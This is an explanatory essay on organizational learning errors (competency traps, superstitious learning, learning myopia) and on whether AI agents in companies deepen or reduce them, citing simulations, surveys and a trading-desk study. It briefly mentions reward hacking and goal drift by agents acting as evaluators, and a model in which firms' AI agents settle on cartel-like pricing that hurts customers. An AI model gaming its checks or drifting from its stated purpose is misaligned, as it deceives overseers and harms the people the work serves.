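# Competency traps and superstitious learning in organizations of people and AI agents

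## How organizations learn, and three ways learning goes wrong

Organizational learning is the process by which a company, public agency or other organized group changes what it does in response to experience. Researchers in sociology, economics and management have studied it since the 1960s, and much of their vocabulary comes from the American organization theorist James G. March and a few co-authors. They found that experience usually makes organizations better at their work but also misleads them in three recurring ways. Organizations get better at inferior methods, credit success to actions that did not cause it, and overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

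These errors are of new interest because companies now give some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work with limited human direction. An organization learns by doing tasks, recording what happened, judging the results and advising on the next decision, and an agent may do any of these. Whether agents make these errors worse or milder is an open question.

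### The learning loop

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, combined the research of the preceding decades into one account, which describes learning as a loop. An organization acts, mostly by following a routine, and compares the outcome with a target. It draws an inference from the comparison and stores it as a new or altered routine, which guides the next action.

A routine, in this sense, is any rule, procedure, strategy or shared belief in which an organization stores what it has learned. The checklist for closing the monthly accounts is a routine, and so is a sales team's belief that nobody buys in August. Routines outlast the people who made them, and they preserve the lesson without the events behind it. A clerk who joins this year learns that large payments need two signatures, but may never hear of the fraud that prompted the rule. This saves a lot of time, but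 it also means that few people can tell when the reason for a rule no longer applies.

The target is called the aspiration level, and an organization judges whether a result is a success or a failure by comparing it with that level. Levitt and March observed that organizations react strongly to the difference between success and failure but only weakly to degrees of either. If sales grow by 4 percent, a firm that aimed for 5 percent will see a failure and a firm that aimed for 3 percent will see a success, so the two will draw opposite lessons from the same result. Organizations also change their aspiration levels, usually in response to past results.

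Most of these ideas come from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, which Richard Cyert and March published in 1963. Levitt and March took from it the rule that an organization is more likely to reuse a routine that has succeeded and less likely to reuse one that has failed. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, took the rest, which describes how a firm responds to meeting or missing its targets. A firm that meets its target searches less for alternatives, lets slack (spare money, time and staff) build up and raises the target. A firm that misses its target searches harder, cuts the slack and lowers the target. In this account, unlike in theories of rational choice, nobody works out the best course of action in advance.

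Organizations do improve with experience. In the 1930s and during the Second World War, researchers found that the labor needed to build an airframe fell steadily as a factory built more of them. The pattern follows the formula C_n = C_1 · n^(−a), where C_1 is the labor needed for the first airframe, C_n is the labor needed for the nth, and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labor per airframe by about a fifth. According to Levitt and March, the curve fits a large number of products, firms and countries reasonably well, though the speed of learning varies widely.

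The curve does not show whether the factory should have been building something else. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) established the terms exploitation, for refining and using what an organization already knows, and exploration, for trying new possibilities. The two compete for the same money and attention, and exploitation has the advantage because its benefits come sooner, more reliably and closer to the people who did the work. An organization that simply follows its feedback will therefore drift toward exploitation, and the drift reinforces itself because each gain in skill makes the familiar activity more rewarding.

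### Competency traps

A competency trap is the most common result of that drift. An organization that gets good results with an inferior routine keeps using it and becomes more skilled at it, so a better routine never gets enough use to produce better results. Suppose a firm keeps its books in an old accounting package, and the staff know every shortcut. A newer package would be faster once they had practice with it, but they have none, so the trial month goes badly. The firm correctly concludes that the old package performed better that month and goes back to it.

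Measured performance reflects both the procedure's potential and the organization's present skill at it, without separating the two. Levitt and March give software systems and the standard typewriter keyboard as examples. They add that a large gap in potential will usually break the trap, because even clumsy use of the new routine then beats skilled use of the old one. In their account, the risk also falls if people pick up a new routine quickly once they start on it, but it rises if the organization is quick to choose among routines on early results.

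An organization can also give up on a better option because of bad luck, without skill playing any part. A restaurant tries a new fish supplier, gets two late deliveries in the first week and ends the contract. Those might have been the only late deliveries of the year, but the restaurant will never know. This is called the hot stove effect. Avoiding an option after bad luck prevents the organization from getting the evidence that would correct its bad impression. Good luck does less lasting harm, because an organization keeps using an option that has worked and so learns its real value.

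### Superstitious learning

In a competency trap the feedback is accurate but incomplete, while in superstitious learning, as Levitt and March use the term, people misread the link between action and outcome, yet the learning feels convincing. In their business example, a company promotes managers whose units did well, whether because of good management or a good market. Everyone who reaches the top therefore has a string of successes to look back on, and top executives as a group come to overestimate how far they can control their firm's risks.

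This kind of error is common where results barely depend on what the organization does. In a boom, nearly any sales method meets the target, so a firm becomes attached to whichever one it tried early. In a slump, no method meets the target, so the firm drops one after another. Both firms feel they are learning. The same error can occur in ordinary times if the target follows performance very closely, because landing above or below it is then nearly a matter of chance.

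Further experience often does not correct such mistakes, partly because the observations are few and much else changes between them, and partly because people interpret history politically. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own decisions and failures to outside forces, and their opponents do the reverse. Supporters of a failed policy tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough.

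### Myopia of time, place and failure

Levinthal and March group further errors under "learning myopia", the tendency to overlook failures, distant effects and the long run.

Their example of learning that neglects the long run is the Ford Motor Company, which became extremely good at making the Model T and cut its cost year after year. Each step toward cheaper production made sense at the time, but switching to the Model A was so hard that Ford shut its factory for a considerable period.

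The myopia of place comes from a practice that helps organizations learn. It is hard to tell what caused what when everything changes at once, so firms divide themselves into departments and let each learn from its own results. The marketing department tries out campaigns, the production department tries out schedules, and each ignores its effects on the other. A discount that looks successful in the sales figures may have forced the factory into a month of overtime. Levinthal and March find the same problem between firms. Other firms can copy a successful new idea, while the firm that developed it bears the cost of its failed attempts, so copying is often the better strategy for any single firm, even though there would be no new ideas to copy if every firm did it.

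As an organization learns what it does well and concentrates on it, it fails less often, and its record comes to consist mostly of successes. A retailer with forty profitable shops in its home region has almost no experience of a shop losing money, so it will probably overestimate its chances of success when it opens in another country.

The same article also describes learning substitution, in which one part of a system adapts fast, so the other parts adapt less and lose the ability to adapt. For example, when clerks smooth over every customer complaint, their managers no longer need to fix the product. Levinthal and March concluded that organizations should expect less from trying to learn better than management writers of the day promised, not that they should stop trying.

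### March's simulation

March's 1991 article also contains a small computer model, and the model yields a result that few people would guess. It runs as follows.

1. Reality is a list of 30 yes-or-no facts, each with the value 1 or −1. The program sets them at random.
2. The organization has 50 members. On each of the 30 points a member believes 1, believes −1 or has no opinion (0), again at random, so that on average the members know nothing.
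3. There is also an organizational code, meaning the official beliefs that live in rules, manuals and customs. It starts with no opinion on anything.
4. In every period, wherever the code has an opinion and a member disagrees, the member switches to the code's view with probability p₁. March calls this socialization.
5. In the same period, the program picks out the members whose beliefs match reality better than the code does, and the code may move to the majority view of that group. If k more of them disagree with the code on some point than agree with it, the code stays as it was with probability (1 − p₂)^k. With p₂ at 0.5 and a margin of three, it therefore changes seven times in eight.

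March ran each setting 80 times. With fixed membership and an unchanging reality, every run ends with the members and the code agreeing on every point, true or false, after which neither changes. March measured how much of reality they had right at that point.

An organization ends up with more accurate beliefs when its members adopt the code slowly. The best outcomes by far came from a code that learns fast (high p₂) and members who learn slowly (low p₁), because the code can improve only by copying members who disagree with it. A member who adopts the official view at once gains, since the code soon becomes more accurate than the average member. But that member may also give up a true belief that the code has not yet picked up, and if nobody else holds it, the organization loses it for good.

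Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to a single fact, which makes the race visible. Let the code be wrong and let exactly one member be right. In each period the code learns from that member with probability q. If it does, everybody ends up right. If it does not, the dissenter conforms with probability p, and then everybody ends up wrong. Otherwise the next period repeats the contest. Adding up the possibilities gives the chance of a good ending:

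q / (p + q − pq)

When q is 0.5, the organization ends up right about 91 percent of the time if the dissenter conforms slowly (p = 0.1) and about 53 percent if they conform quickly (p = 0.9). The number of other members makes no difference.

Mixing fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) with slow ones (p₁ = 0.1) also helps. March found that, for any average rate of socialization, a mixed group finished with more knowledge than a uniform one. By Jo's formula for two dissenters, with q again at 0.5, two members who both conform at a rate of 0.5 save the organization 76 percent of the time, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 save it 91 percent of the time. But March pointed out that slow learners contribute most of the improvement on the way to agreement while fast learners enjoy most of it, so no individual has an obvious reason to be slow.

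Turnover, the replacement of members by newcomers with random beliefs, is another source of disagreement. Newcomers know less than the people they replace, but what they know is less redundant, and a moderate inflow of them improves the code when socialization is fast. Turnover becomes essential when reality changes. March let each fact flip with a probability of 2 percent per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge first rose and then sank to the level of guessing, because a group in full agreement had nothing left to learn from. With 10 percent turnover per period, the code's knowledge held at a moderate level.

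Chanda and Kent Miller tried to rebuild March's model from the text of the article alone and could not reproduce the graphs, as Chanda recounts in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* (2021). When March sent them the original program, they found three features that the article either did not mention or described differently. Removing them made March's findings stronger. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, used March's program and reproduced the basic results, then showed how much they depend on turnover. In a stable environment, knowledge peaked when about 1 percent of members left per period. Above roughly 3 percent, the main result reversed, and fast socialization did better than slow. In a changing environment, the reversal came above roughly 10 percent. So fast learning does harm when it uses up the disagreement in an organization, but it does much less harm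 when something, such as turnover, keeps bringing in new disagreement.

March's result also depends on members' initial beliefs, which in his model are equally divided among true, false and neutral. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and McKelvey, 2018) found that fast socialization works better than slow if false beliefs predominate strongly enough at the start. A plausible reading is that dissent protects an organization only if some of the dissenters are right.

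The model also assumes that members who are better informed than the code can always be identified, even though nobody in it observes reality. Real organizations have to identify them through appraisals, audits and results, which leave room for superstitious learning. To test what happens when organizations get this wrong, Rodan had the code learn from the longest-serving members instead of the best-informed. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization learned nothing.

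Other researchers have used the NK landscape, a simulated search problem with N yes-or-no choices in which each choice's payoff depends on K others. A firm can improve one choice at a time when K is zero, but when K is high, each change affects the payoffs of several other choices, and step-by-step improvement soon gets stuck. Chanda and colleagues summarize a 2007 study by David Lazer and Allan Friedman that used such a landscape to compare communication networks. On complex problems, a network that spread information more efficiently did better in the short run but worse in the long run. This is close to March's result, even though the model has no organizational code. Both results come from models, which can show that the mechanism is coherent but not how much of any real company's trouble comes from it.

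### Where AI agents enter the loop

Levitt and March thought that automated systems for finding and applying stored routines would make retrieval more reliable, which they saw as a mixed blessing. People who consult memory carelessly sometimes do something new by accident, and a reliable system removes those accidents. March argued that more data and more detailed analysis tend to increase the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality, which protects a firm from finishing last but may lower its chance of finishing first. Both arguments concerned the software of the 1980s, and neither article tested them. Today's agents run on language models, whose output varies from one run to the next, so applying the point about lost accidents to them would require further evidence.

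The structure does carry over. Agent memory consists of notes, lessons or procedures that an agent stores from past runs and reads before later ones. An agent that fails to install a program because it lacks permission may write a note to ask for permission first. Such a note is a routine in Levitt and March's full sense, since it preserves the lesson and usually drops the history behind it. It can also spread much faster than customs do among people. If fifty agents read the same file before every run, March's socialization rate comes close to 1.

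In a hybrid organization, where people and AI agents share the work and the decisions, agents can take up four positions in the loop:

- As actors they carry out the routines, for instance by writing software or answering customers, and so produce the experience from which the organization learns.
- As record keepers they write the logs, summaries and memory entries, which settles what later readers will take to have happened.
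- As evaluators they compare outcomes with targets. This is the step that March's model takes for granted.
- As advisers they recommend a course of action and leave the choice to a person.

The evaluator's position invites two errors that the older literature described in other forms. One is reward hacking, passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the work it was meant to test. The other is goal drift, in which an organization or agent gradually comes to pursue something other than its stated purpose. A single agent can also hold several positions at once. If it writes a program, grades it and records the lesson, it completes the entire loop without human involvement.

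### How far companies use agents

Large companies have quickly expanded their use of AI agents, but most smaller firms have not. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Forty percent of respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year before. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22 percent. Adoption is furthest along in software, where 31 percent of respondents at the larger companies were scaling coding agents.

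Surveys of ordinary firms show more modest use of AI. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, used answers that the Banque de France collected from about 7,000 firms between February and April. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 67 percent used generative AI, but only a quarter of these users, or about one in six firms of that size, had coding tools, agents or anything similar.

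Most American figures cover AI of every kind, and they vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared two survey estimates from late 2025, one of 18 percent and the other of 78 percent. The lower estimate counts every firm equally, while the higher one weights firms by their number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, the same kind of weighting raises the share of firms using AI in some business function from 18 to 32 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and samples. The unweighted share rose to just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's report on a U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

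*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56 percent of respondents either let certain changes to live systems go ahead on automated evaluations without human review or were building toward that within a year, down from 75 percent in July. That drop is suspiciously large for one month, and a different mix of respondents may account for some of it, but even the lower figure means that many of these organizations have automated the evaluator's position in the loop for some results, or plan to.

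How much firms use AI for advice is harder to measure. Half of McKinsey's respondents said that AI helps them make better decisions, and in the Census paper 45 percent of the firms that use AI apply it to strategy and business development. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

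### Three views

There are three views on how AI agents will affect the errors of organizational learning. Pessimists expect agents to worsen the errors, because agents repeat, record and spread an organization's present methods faster than people can. Optimists expect agents to reduce them, because agents make it easier to try alternatives and to keep a full record that includes failures. The third view, from organizational design, is that agents can do either, depending on who acts, who remembers and who judges.

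## The case that AI agents deepen these errors

In March's simulation, an organization could correct its official beliefs only while some of its members still disagreed with them. The pessimistic view of AI agents builds on that result. If one piece of software makes a decision that dozens of people used to make in their own ways, the organization has fewer differences to learn from.

### One model in place of many judgments

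Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) made this argument in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* about machine learning, software that fits a statistical model to past data and uses it to decide new cases. People often handle the same kind of case differently because they have different experience and reason for themselves about what will work. An organization therefore uses several versions of a routine at once and can see which works better. A statistical model instead applies the pattern that best fits the past data to every case.

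Balasubramanian gives hiring as an example in *AI and Machine Learning*. A company has 100 applications for a job and wants the five best candidates. Reading them all could take a person days. A trained model picks five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not fit the pattern it learned.

The damage can go beyond that one candidate. Suppose four managers used to choose whom to hire, and one of them favored people who had changed careers. The company would have hired a few career changers and found out how well they worked. If the model scores career changers low, the company hires none, and next year's data will contain no successful ones to correct the score.

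Balasubramanian and colleagues also expect the organization to lose causal, contextual and general knowledge of its routines, which is roughly knowledge of why a routine works, where it applies and what people can learn from it about other problems. A manager who has hired badly usually has some idea of what went wrong, but a low score comes without an explanation. The organization may not notice the loss until somebody has to repair the model. The researchers argue that less variety and less understanding together make learning myopia worse.

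They call this a risk that some circumstances increase and others reduce. Their article is theoretical and covers software that replaces human decisions, not software that only advises people. Balasubramanian has since pointed out that it does not cover generative AI either, and concedes that newer tools may absorb more of what people know. Balasubramanian still expects people to be better, in many contexts, at recognizing mistakes and considering a wide range of options. An agent built on a language model can at least propose alternatives and give reasons for a choice, so it is unclear how much of the argument applies to such agents.

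### How a wrong estimate survives good results

Lack of variety matters more because results often don't reveal a poor choice. Suppose a firm's present way of selling reliably earns 8 a month. Another way would earn 10, but the firm's best estimate for it is 7, so it doesn't switch. It goes on earning 8 a month, as forecast, and sees no sign of a mistake.

Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. Everyone makes the best choice given their own forecasts, and experience never contradicts those forecasts because the wrong ones are about actions nobody takes. A wrong first guess is enough to keep the firm from trying the other method. This differs from a competency trap, because the firm might be good at the other method from the first day, and from the hot stove effect, because the firm never had bad luck with it.

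How long the firm stays stuck depends on how confident it is in its estimate of 7. Suppose it sees a one-in-four chance that the other method earns 10 and a three-in-four chance that it earns 6, and a month's trial would settle which is true. The trial costs 1 on average, and a quarter of the time it reveals a gain of 2 in every later month, so it is worth running if the firm plans more than two months beyond it. If the firm sees only a 2 percent chance of 10 and otherwise expects slightly under 7, it would have to plan more than 25 months beyond the trial. The firm therefore stays trapped only if it is confident in a mistaken estimate or has a short planning horizon.

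Another month of success with the present method does not change the odds of either possibility, because both predict 8 for that method.

### A market run by AI agents

Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, built a mathematical model of a market in which every firm can end up in this position. Each firm hands its choice of business model to its own AI agent and carries out whatever the agent picks. A business model here means a set of activities and the resources that support them. The agents do not communicate, and each has three things to work with:

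- A catalog of business models holds every one that the agent could assemble from the material it started with. The catalog is finite but may run to trillions of entries.
- A catalog of consequences lists the outcomes that the agent can record, such as prices, costs and market share.
- A list of theories forecasts the consequences of each business model. Every theory starts with some weight above zero, and one of them is correct.

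In each period the agent picks the business model with the highest forecast profit over a fixed number of periods, counting later profits for less. It then observes the outcome and adjusts the weight of each theory by Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × probability the theory gave to the outcome ÷ the sum of that product over all theories

The agent observes outcomes only for the business model its firm used. Neshenko and Ryall deliberately made their other assumptions favorable to the agents, because they wanted to know what would go wrong even if the technology worked about as well as its present design allows.

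They prove that, with probability 1, the market reaches an approximate self-confirming equilibrium after a finite time. From then on, each agent's forecasts of its own firm's experience lie within any chosen margin of the true probabilities, and each agent makes the best choice according to those forecasts. This happens because the formula keeps reducing the weight of any theory that forecasts the firm's experience badly, until that theory no longer matters. But a theory that is right about the firm's experience and wrong about untried business models loses no weight, because the data don't cover those models.

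In their worked example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. An agent can choose an output of 22.5 (low), 30 (middle) or 45 (high). The low output is half a monopolist's output, so if both firms choose it, they share a monopolist's profit. One time in ten, noise replaces the price with one of five others.

Each agent starts with an estimated profit of 837 for the low output, 778 for the middle and 534 for the high, so both choose the low one. Their actual profits then average about 960, above the estimate, so both keep choosing it. A firm that moved alone to the middle output would earn about 1,080, but its agent's estimate for that output remains 778 because the agent never tries it. The two firms therefore charge a cartel's price without any agreement or threat.

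This trap is unusual because the firms' mistake benefits both of them and hurts their customers. If both firms moved to the middle output, each would earn only about 880. Neshenko and Ryall also chose the starting estimates to make the logic easy to follow, and the example compares profits for only one period, so the agents see no value in a trial whose benefits come later.

A market in this state can still look active. A firm might settle on a business model of researching customers' wishes and launching new products, and keep launching them for years. But the agents stop adopting untried business models, and this can happen long before they have tried most of the catalog.

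### What a new business model changes, and why managers may not want one

In Neshenko and Ryall's model, only a person can add a business model that the agent could not have put together itself. They give the example of a retailer whose catalog contains a low-price chain and a high-quality chain. The retailer's agent can combine the two into a chain with decent quality at fairly low prices. This chain may be new to the world, but the agent could already build it from the catalog. Then the marketing managers discover that customers disagree about what quality is. The agent cannot consider shops aimed at a single segment until the managers add customer segments to the data and matching business models to the catalog.

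Such an addition restarts the learning. The agent's theories have to cover the new entry, and someone has to supply the first estimates for it. If the firm adopts the new business model, its rivals' agents may meet outcomes they have no category for. Eventually the market settles into another self-confirming equilibrium, which may be better for the firm that caused the upheaval but can still leave good options untried.

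This remedy goes further than some cases require. In the example of 8 and 10, the better option was already available, so nobody had to invent one, and somebody only had to insist on trying it.

Managers may still prefer to leave a profitable agent alone. Neshenko and Ryall consider a manager who could pay for a single search for a more efficient business model. By their calculation, the search is worthwhile only if

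η · δ^d · (2ω − 1) · s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η · (1 − δ^d) · V

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the expected saving per period, and δ is the present value of a dollar received one period later. d is the number of periods the agents need to settle down again, and ω is the chance that the market then returns to its comfortable state instead of turning fiercely competitive. K is the cost of the search, φ is the cost of the disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

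V, the value of the present course, counts among the costs, so the better the present course is going, the more a new business model must save to be worthwhile. Suppose a manager sees a 50 percent chance of finding a new model and an 80 percent chance that the market calms down again. Relearning takes two years, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, and search and disruption together cost $3 million. The new model then has to save about $0.73 million a year if the present course is worth $20 million, and about $1.45 million a year if it is worth $100 million. If the manager thinks fierce competition is at least as likely as a calm market, no saving is large enough.

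The formula makes two rough approximations. Neshenko and Ryall describe the bad outcome as one in which profits fall toward zero, but the formula subtracts only an amount equal to the saving, which understates the search's risk. It also treats the firm as earning nothing while the agents relearn, which overstates the search's cost. Correcting either would change the thresholds, but a higher V would still discourage the search unless relearning cost the firm nothing and profits were safe. Cyert and March's firm also searched less once it met its target, but it did so out of habit, whereas the manager here does so after careful calculation.

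### Groups that stop talking things through

Neshenko and Ryall treat each firm as a single decision maker, whereas Sirkka Jarvenpaa and Liisa Välikangas consider what happens among the people inside it. Their essay *Organizational Learning Lens* (2025) examines what three theories of organizational learning assume about experience, continuity and time. One of these theories holds that people learn a trade by sharing experience with others who practice it. Jarvenpaa and Välikangas argue that digital technology opens new ways to learn but may also reduce an organization's intelligence. A panel at the Academy of Management, *Toward Digital Kill or Renaissance* (2025), debated whether such technology kills or renews organizational learning.

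In the Texas McCombs interview *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, Jarvenpaa says the damage happens when staff treat an AI system's answer as knowledge, although the answer is separated from its sources and doesn't show what is missing. Staff also get the answer before anyone has talked about the problem. Jarvenpaa describes watching a colleague give a presentation and seeing from the colleague's expression that something is wrong, though neither of them can yet say what. Talking would let them put it into words, but a faster process may leave no time for that.

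Teams may also stop checking answers together. An AI system helping plan a marketing campaign may have no information about the trouble a similar campaign caused earlier, and a discussion gives anyone who remembers it a chance to speak up. However, an agent with access to the old campaign's files might find the trouble before anyone recalled it.

Jarvenpaa's evidence from actual organizations is thin. Jarvenpaa reports that public agencies in Northern Europe found most of their staff using language models, but that the agencies were not necessarily learning from it. This observation has no comparison group, and agencies were not known for learning quickly before. Jarvenpaa does not want to remove the tools. One suggestion is to have the language model question staff to see how well they understand its answer.

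### What the argument takes for granted

The case that agents deepen these errors depends on firms handing decisions over to them, and few have handed over anything as large as strategy. Neshenko and Ryall know of no AI system that does all of a strategist's work. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue in which their article appeared, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the reasoning is deepest. That would still fit the pessimists' case. Decisions with clear measures, such as how much stock to hold, tend to bring quick feedback, and Levinthal and March expected organizations that follow quick feedback to neglect the long run.

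The case also depends on the agents' decisions varying less than those of the people they replace. This is plausible where every branch of a company uses the same model with the same instructions, and if competitors buy similar agents, decisions could become more uniform across a whole industry. But language models do not give the same answer every time, and researchers would need to measure whether the answers offer real alternatives or differ only in wording.

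The argument also requires that agents can't get evidence about untried options. In Neshenko and Ryall's model, an agent learns only from its own firm's results, though these may include what it can see of its rivals. Real agents can read about other companies' experience and run small experiments. If they chose an option other than the favorite in one decision out of fifty, they would eventually find the 10 in the small example. With trillions of options, they could try only a tiny fraction, so somebody would have to choose the trials sensibly.

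Two further assumptions keep the market still. One is that the link between business models and results never changes. If it did, forecasts that used to be accurate would start to fail, and the agents would have a reason to search again. The other is that an agent cannot add to its own catalog. Neshenko and Ryall argue that people can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete and investigate, while present AI cannot. Their evidence is largely research published between 2017 and 2024, on much weaker systems than today's. An agent that writes its own tools, or stores new procedures in its memory, already changes what it can do. But the model needs only the weaker assumption that managers know some things their agents do not.

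The case is weakest in its comparison of agents with people. Human organizations get stuck in self-confirming equilibria too, and Neshenko and Ryall cite a 2002 study by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman in which managers kept neglecting improvements for this reason. The claim that agents *deepen* the error requires evidence that they get stuck sooner, more often or for longer. Neshenko and Ryall say that delegation speeds up the process, but their theorem sets no limit on how long it takes and doesn't compare agents with human managers. Levitt and March's point about accidents could supply that comparison. People who are careless, bored or stubborn sometimes try the option worth 10 against all advice. If agents do so less often, they would tend to stay stuck for longer.

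### What should happen if the argument is right

Neshenko and Ryall name three signs that a market has reached this state. Forecasts for the business models in use match the results, each choice is close to the best one by the agent's own forecasts, and first uses of new business models become rare. Unfortunately, a firm that had already found the best option would show the same signs. To tell the two apart, somebody has to try what the agents have passed over. The pessimistic view as a whole makes several predictions that observers could check:

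- After agents take over a type of decision, the organization tries fewer methods for the first time than it would have if people had gone on deciding, even though the agents could propose many more.
- When a company orders trials of options that its agents rejected, a fair number turn out better than the agents forecast, and some beat the method in use. If hardly any do, the agents were probably right to reject them.
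- Branches and teams come to work in more similar ways, and their staff find it harder to explain why a routine works or when it should not apply.
- Teams that use AI heavily repeat mistakes that other teams in the same organization have already made.
- The more profitable an agent's present course is, the less often managers add something new to its options. Neshenko and Ryall expect exceptions among firms that can raise money cheaply, such as utilities and conglomerates, because these can afford to wait for the benefits.
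- When managers do add a new business model and the firm adopts it, the agents' forecasts get worse for a while before they improve, and the firm's later choices change.

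## The case that AI agents reduce these errors

Optimists and pessimists both start from March's simulation, in which the organization stopped learning once everyone agreed, and newcomers helped because they brought different beliefs. An AI agent that has learned from other evidence can help in the same way, and nobody has to leave to make room for it. Optimists therefore expect well-built agents to restore some of the variety in beliefs that is lost as people adopt their organization's views.

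### Machine learners in March's model

Timo Sturm and seven co-authors added machine learners to March's model in 2021. Sturm's *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023) summarizes the results and contrasts them with those of Balasubramanian and colleagues, who expect machine learning to worsen learning myopia.

People in the extended model still learn from the organizational code, and the code still learns from well-informed people. In *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning*, Zhang (2023) describes machines that take input from people, learn independently, and keep adding what they learn to the organization's shared knowledge. How well a machine learns at the outset depends on the effort people put into setting it up. People can later reconfigure it to match their current understanding of the problem.

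"Exploration" here means only that people adopt the official beliefs slowly, and "exploitation" that they adopt them fast. The main result is that capable machines reduce the need for human exploration, so people can learn at the pace they prefer and the organization loses little.

Jo's one-fact version of March's model shows how this could work, although Sturm's team did not use it. In that version, a lone member who was right but conformed quickly corrected the organization's mistake about 53 percent of the time. Suppose the organization adds a machine that has an 80 percent chance of being right, regardless of what the people believe, and that never changes its answer. If the machine is right, the code eventually learns from it. If it is wrong, it has no effect on the code, and the outcome depends on the member as before. The organization then ends up right about 91 percent of the time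 (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.53), which is as good as having a member who conforms slowly. But a machine trained on the official beliefs would repeat the official mistake, and the figure would stay at 53 percent.

Reconfiguration mostly helps, but its effect depends on both the machines and the people:

| | People adopt official beliefs fast | People adopt official beliefs slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that start out weak | More adjustment helps, with diminishing returns | More adjustment helps, with increasing returns |
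| Machines that start out strong | The effect weakens as adjustment increases | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

The harmful case is a bit surprising because it combines good machines with the slow learners March recommended. A plausible explanation is that slow learners hold on to many mistaken beliefs, and constant adjustment replaces what a good machine has found with those beliefs. Sturm still concludes that an organization needs at least moderate adjustment, and that people who know the subject should take part instead of leaving it to the IT department.

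The remaining result is that capable machines reduce the need for steady staff turnover that March's organization had in a changing environment. They help more the faster the environment changes, because they quickly add knowledgeable people's beliefs to the organization's shared knowledge. But people still have to explore in a changing environment, so machines relieve them less than in a stable one. The organization also has to spend heavily on setting the machines up and coordinating them with people.

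All of this assumes that the machines are capable. The simulation shows what a capable and fairly independent machine would do for an organization, but not how many companies have one.

### An assistant for every person

*The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up simulation that paired people with artificial assistants. Each partner could pass on knowledge from areas the other would not otherwise see. The organization performed best when the partners aligned their learning and influenced each other equally. Hendriks adds in *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning* that the assistants reduced learning myopia.

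Balance plausibly matters because a salesperson who always defers to the assistant makes no use of what they know about the customers, and the assistant adds nothing if the salesperson always overrides it. But alignment also has a drawback, which Sturm calls a dilemma. People and machines are useful to each other because they differ, and they probably become more alike as they share more.

Agents also act on what they learn, and their actions can change what the organization believes. Hendriks gives the example of an AI system that selects job candidates by criteria it has learned on its own and so gradually changes the company's idea of a good candidate. This is close to the pessimists' worry about hiring. Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues (2024) simulated such a process in *Organizational Learning and Enactment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* and found that organizations do best when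 both people and AI act for them, though much depends on how the people learn. According to Hendriks, people and AI may not need to coordinate these actions closely as long as they regularly realign their beliefs.

Real people may be less receptive than the best simulated ones. Hendriks also ran a laboratory experiment in which teams could give AI members different roles and personalities. The AI members could improve a team's performance by adding other perspectives, but people consistently favored their own expertise in the final decision and often passed over better solutions from the AI.

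### A trading desk that learned from its machine

The best field evidence for the optimists comes from the asset manager Allianz Global Investors, where Sturm and colleagues followed a trading desk from December 2020 to April 2021. For each order, a trader picks one of more than 190 algorithms supplied by brokers. The company had also built a machine-learning system that made this choice by itself for many orders. The system chose among 22 algorithms preselected by the traders and used only four measurements of the market. It learned from about 5,500 of its own trades and about 1,000 by the traders.

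For the first 56 business days, the traders worked without the system's advice. For the next 40 days, a window showed them, for every order, the system's estimate of how well each algorithm would do and the number of past trades behind that estimate. The traders' choices matched the system's in 5.3 percent of trades before the window was introduced and 34 percent afterward. Neither the traders nor the system did better than the other on average, but the whole desk's performance rose by more than chance would easily explain.

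The display is a simple remedy for the hot stove effect. It distinguishes an unfavorable estimate based on three trades from one based on three hundred, so traders can see which options the desk has barely tried. In rare and difficult market conditions, the traders followed the advice less and used the display more to look for these options. In familiar conditions, it gave them tested alternatives to their own habits.

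The system also learned from the traders, who used a wider range of algorithms. After retraining on their trades, it most often recommended a different algorithm in simple market conditions, and it added two algorithms to its advice. Sturm thinks that giving more trades to the machine without this exchange would have risked stagnation. On the trading desk the people explored and the machine mostly refined, whereas in the simulation machines took over exploration from people.

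This evidence comes from one desk over a few months, with no comparison desk, so a change in the market could account for some of the improvement. When the advice started, the company also began holding back a random third of the machine's usual trades to balance the work between the machine and the traders. The traders may have received a different mix of orders as a result, which could explain part of the jump from 5.3 to 34 percent.

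### A discovery that outlasted the machines

An organization gains little in the long run if a better method disappears with the machine that found it. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would keep such a method, in an experiment where 1,155 participants worked on a puzzle in which short-sighted choices do badly.

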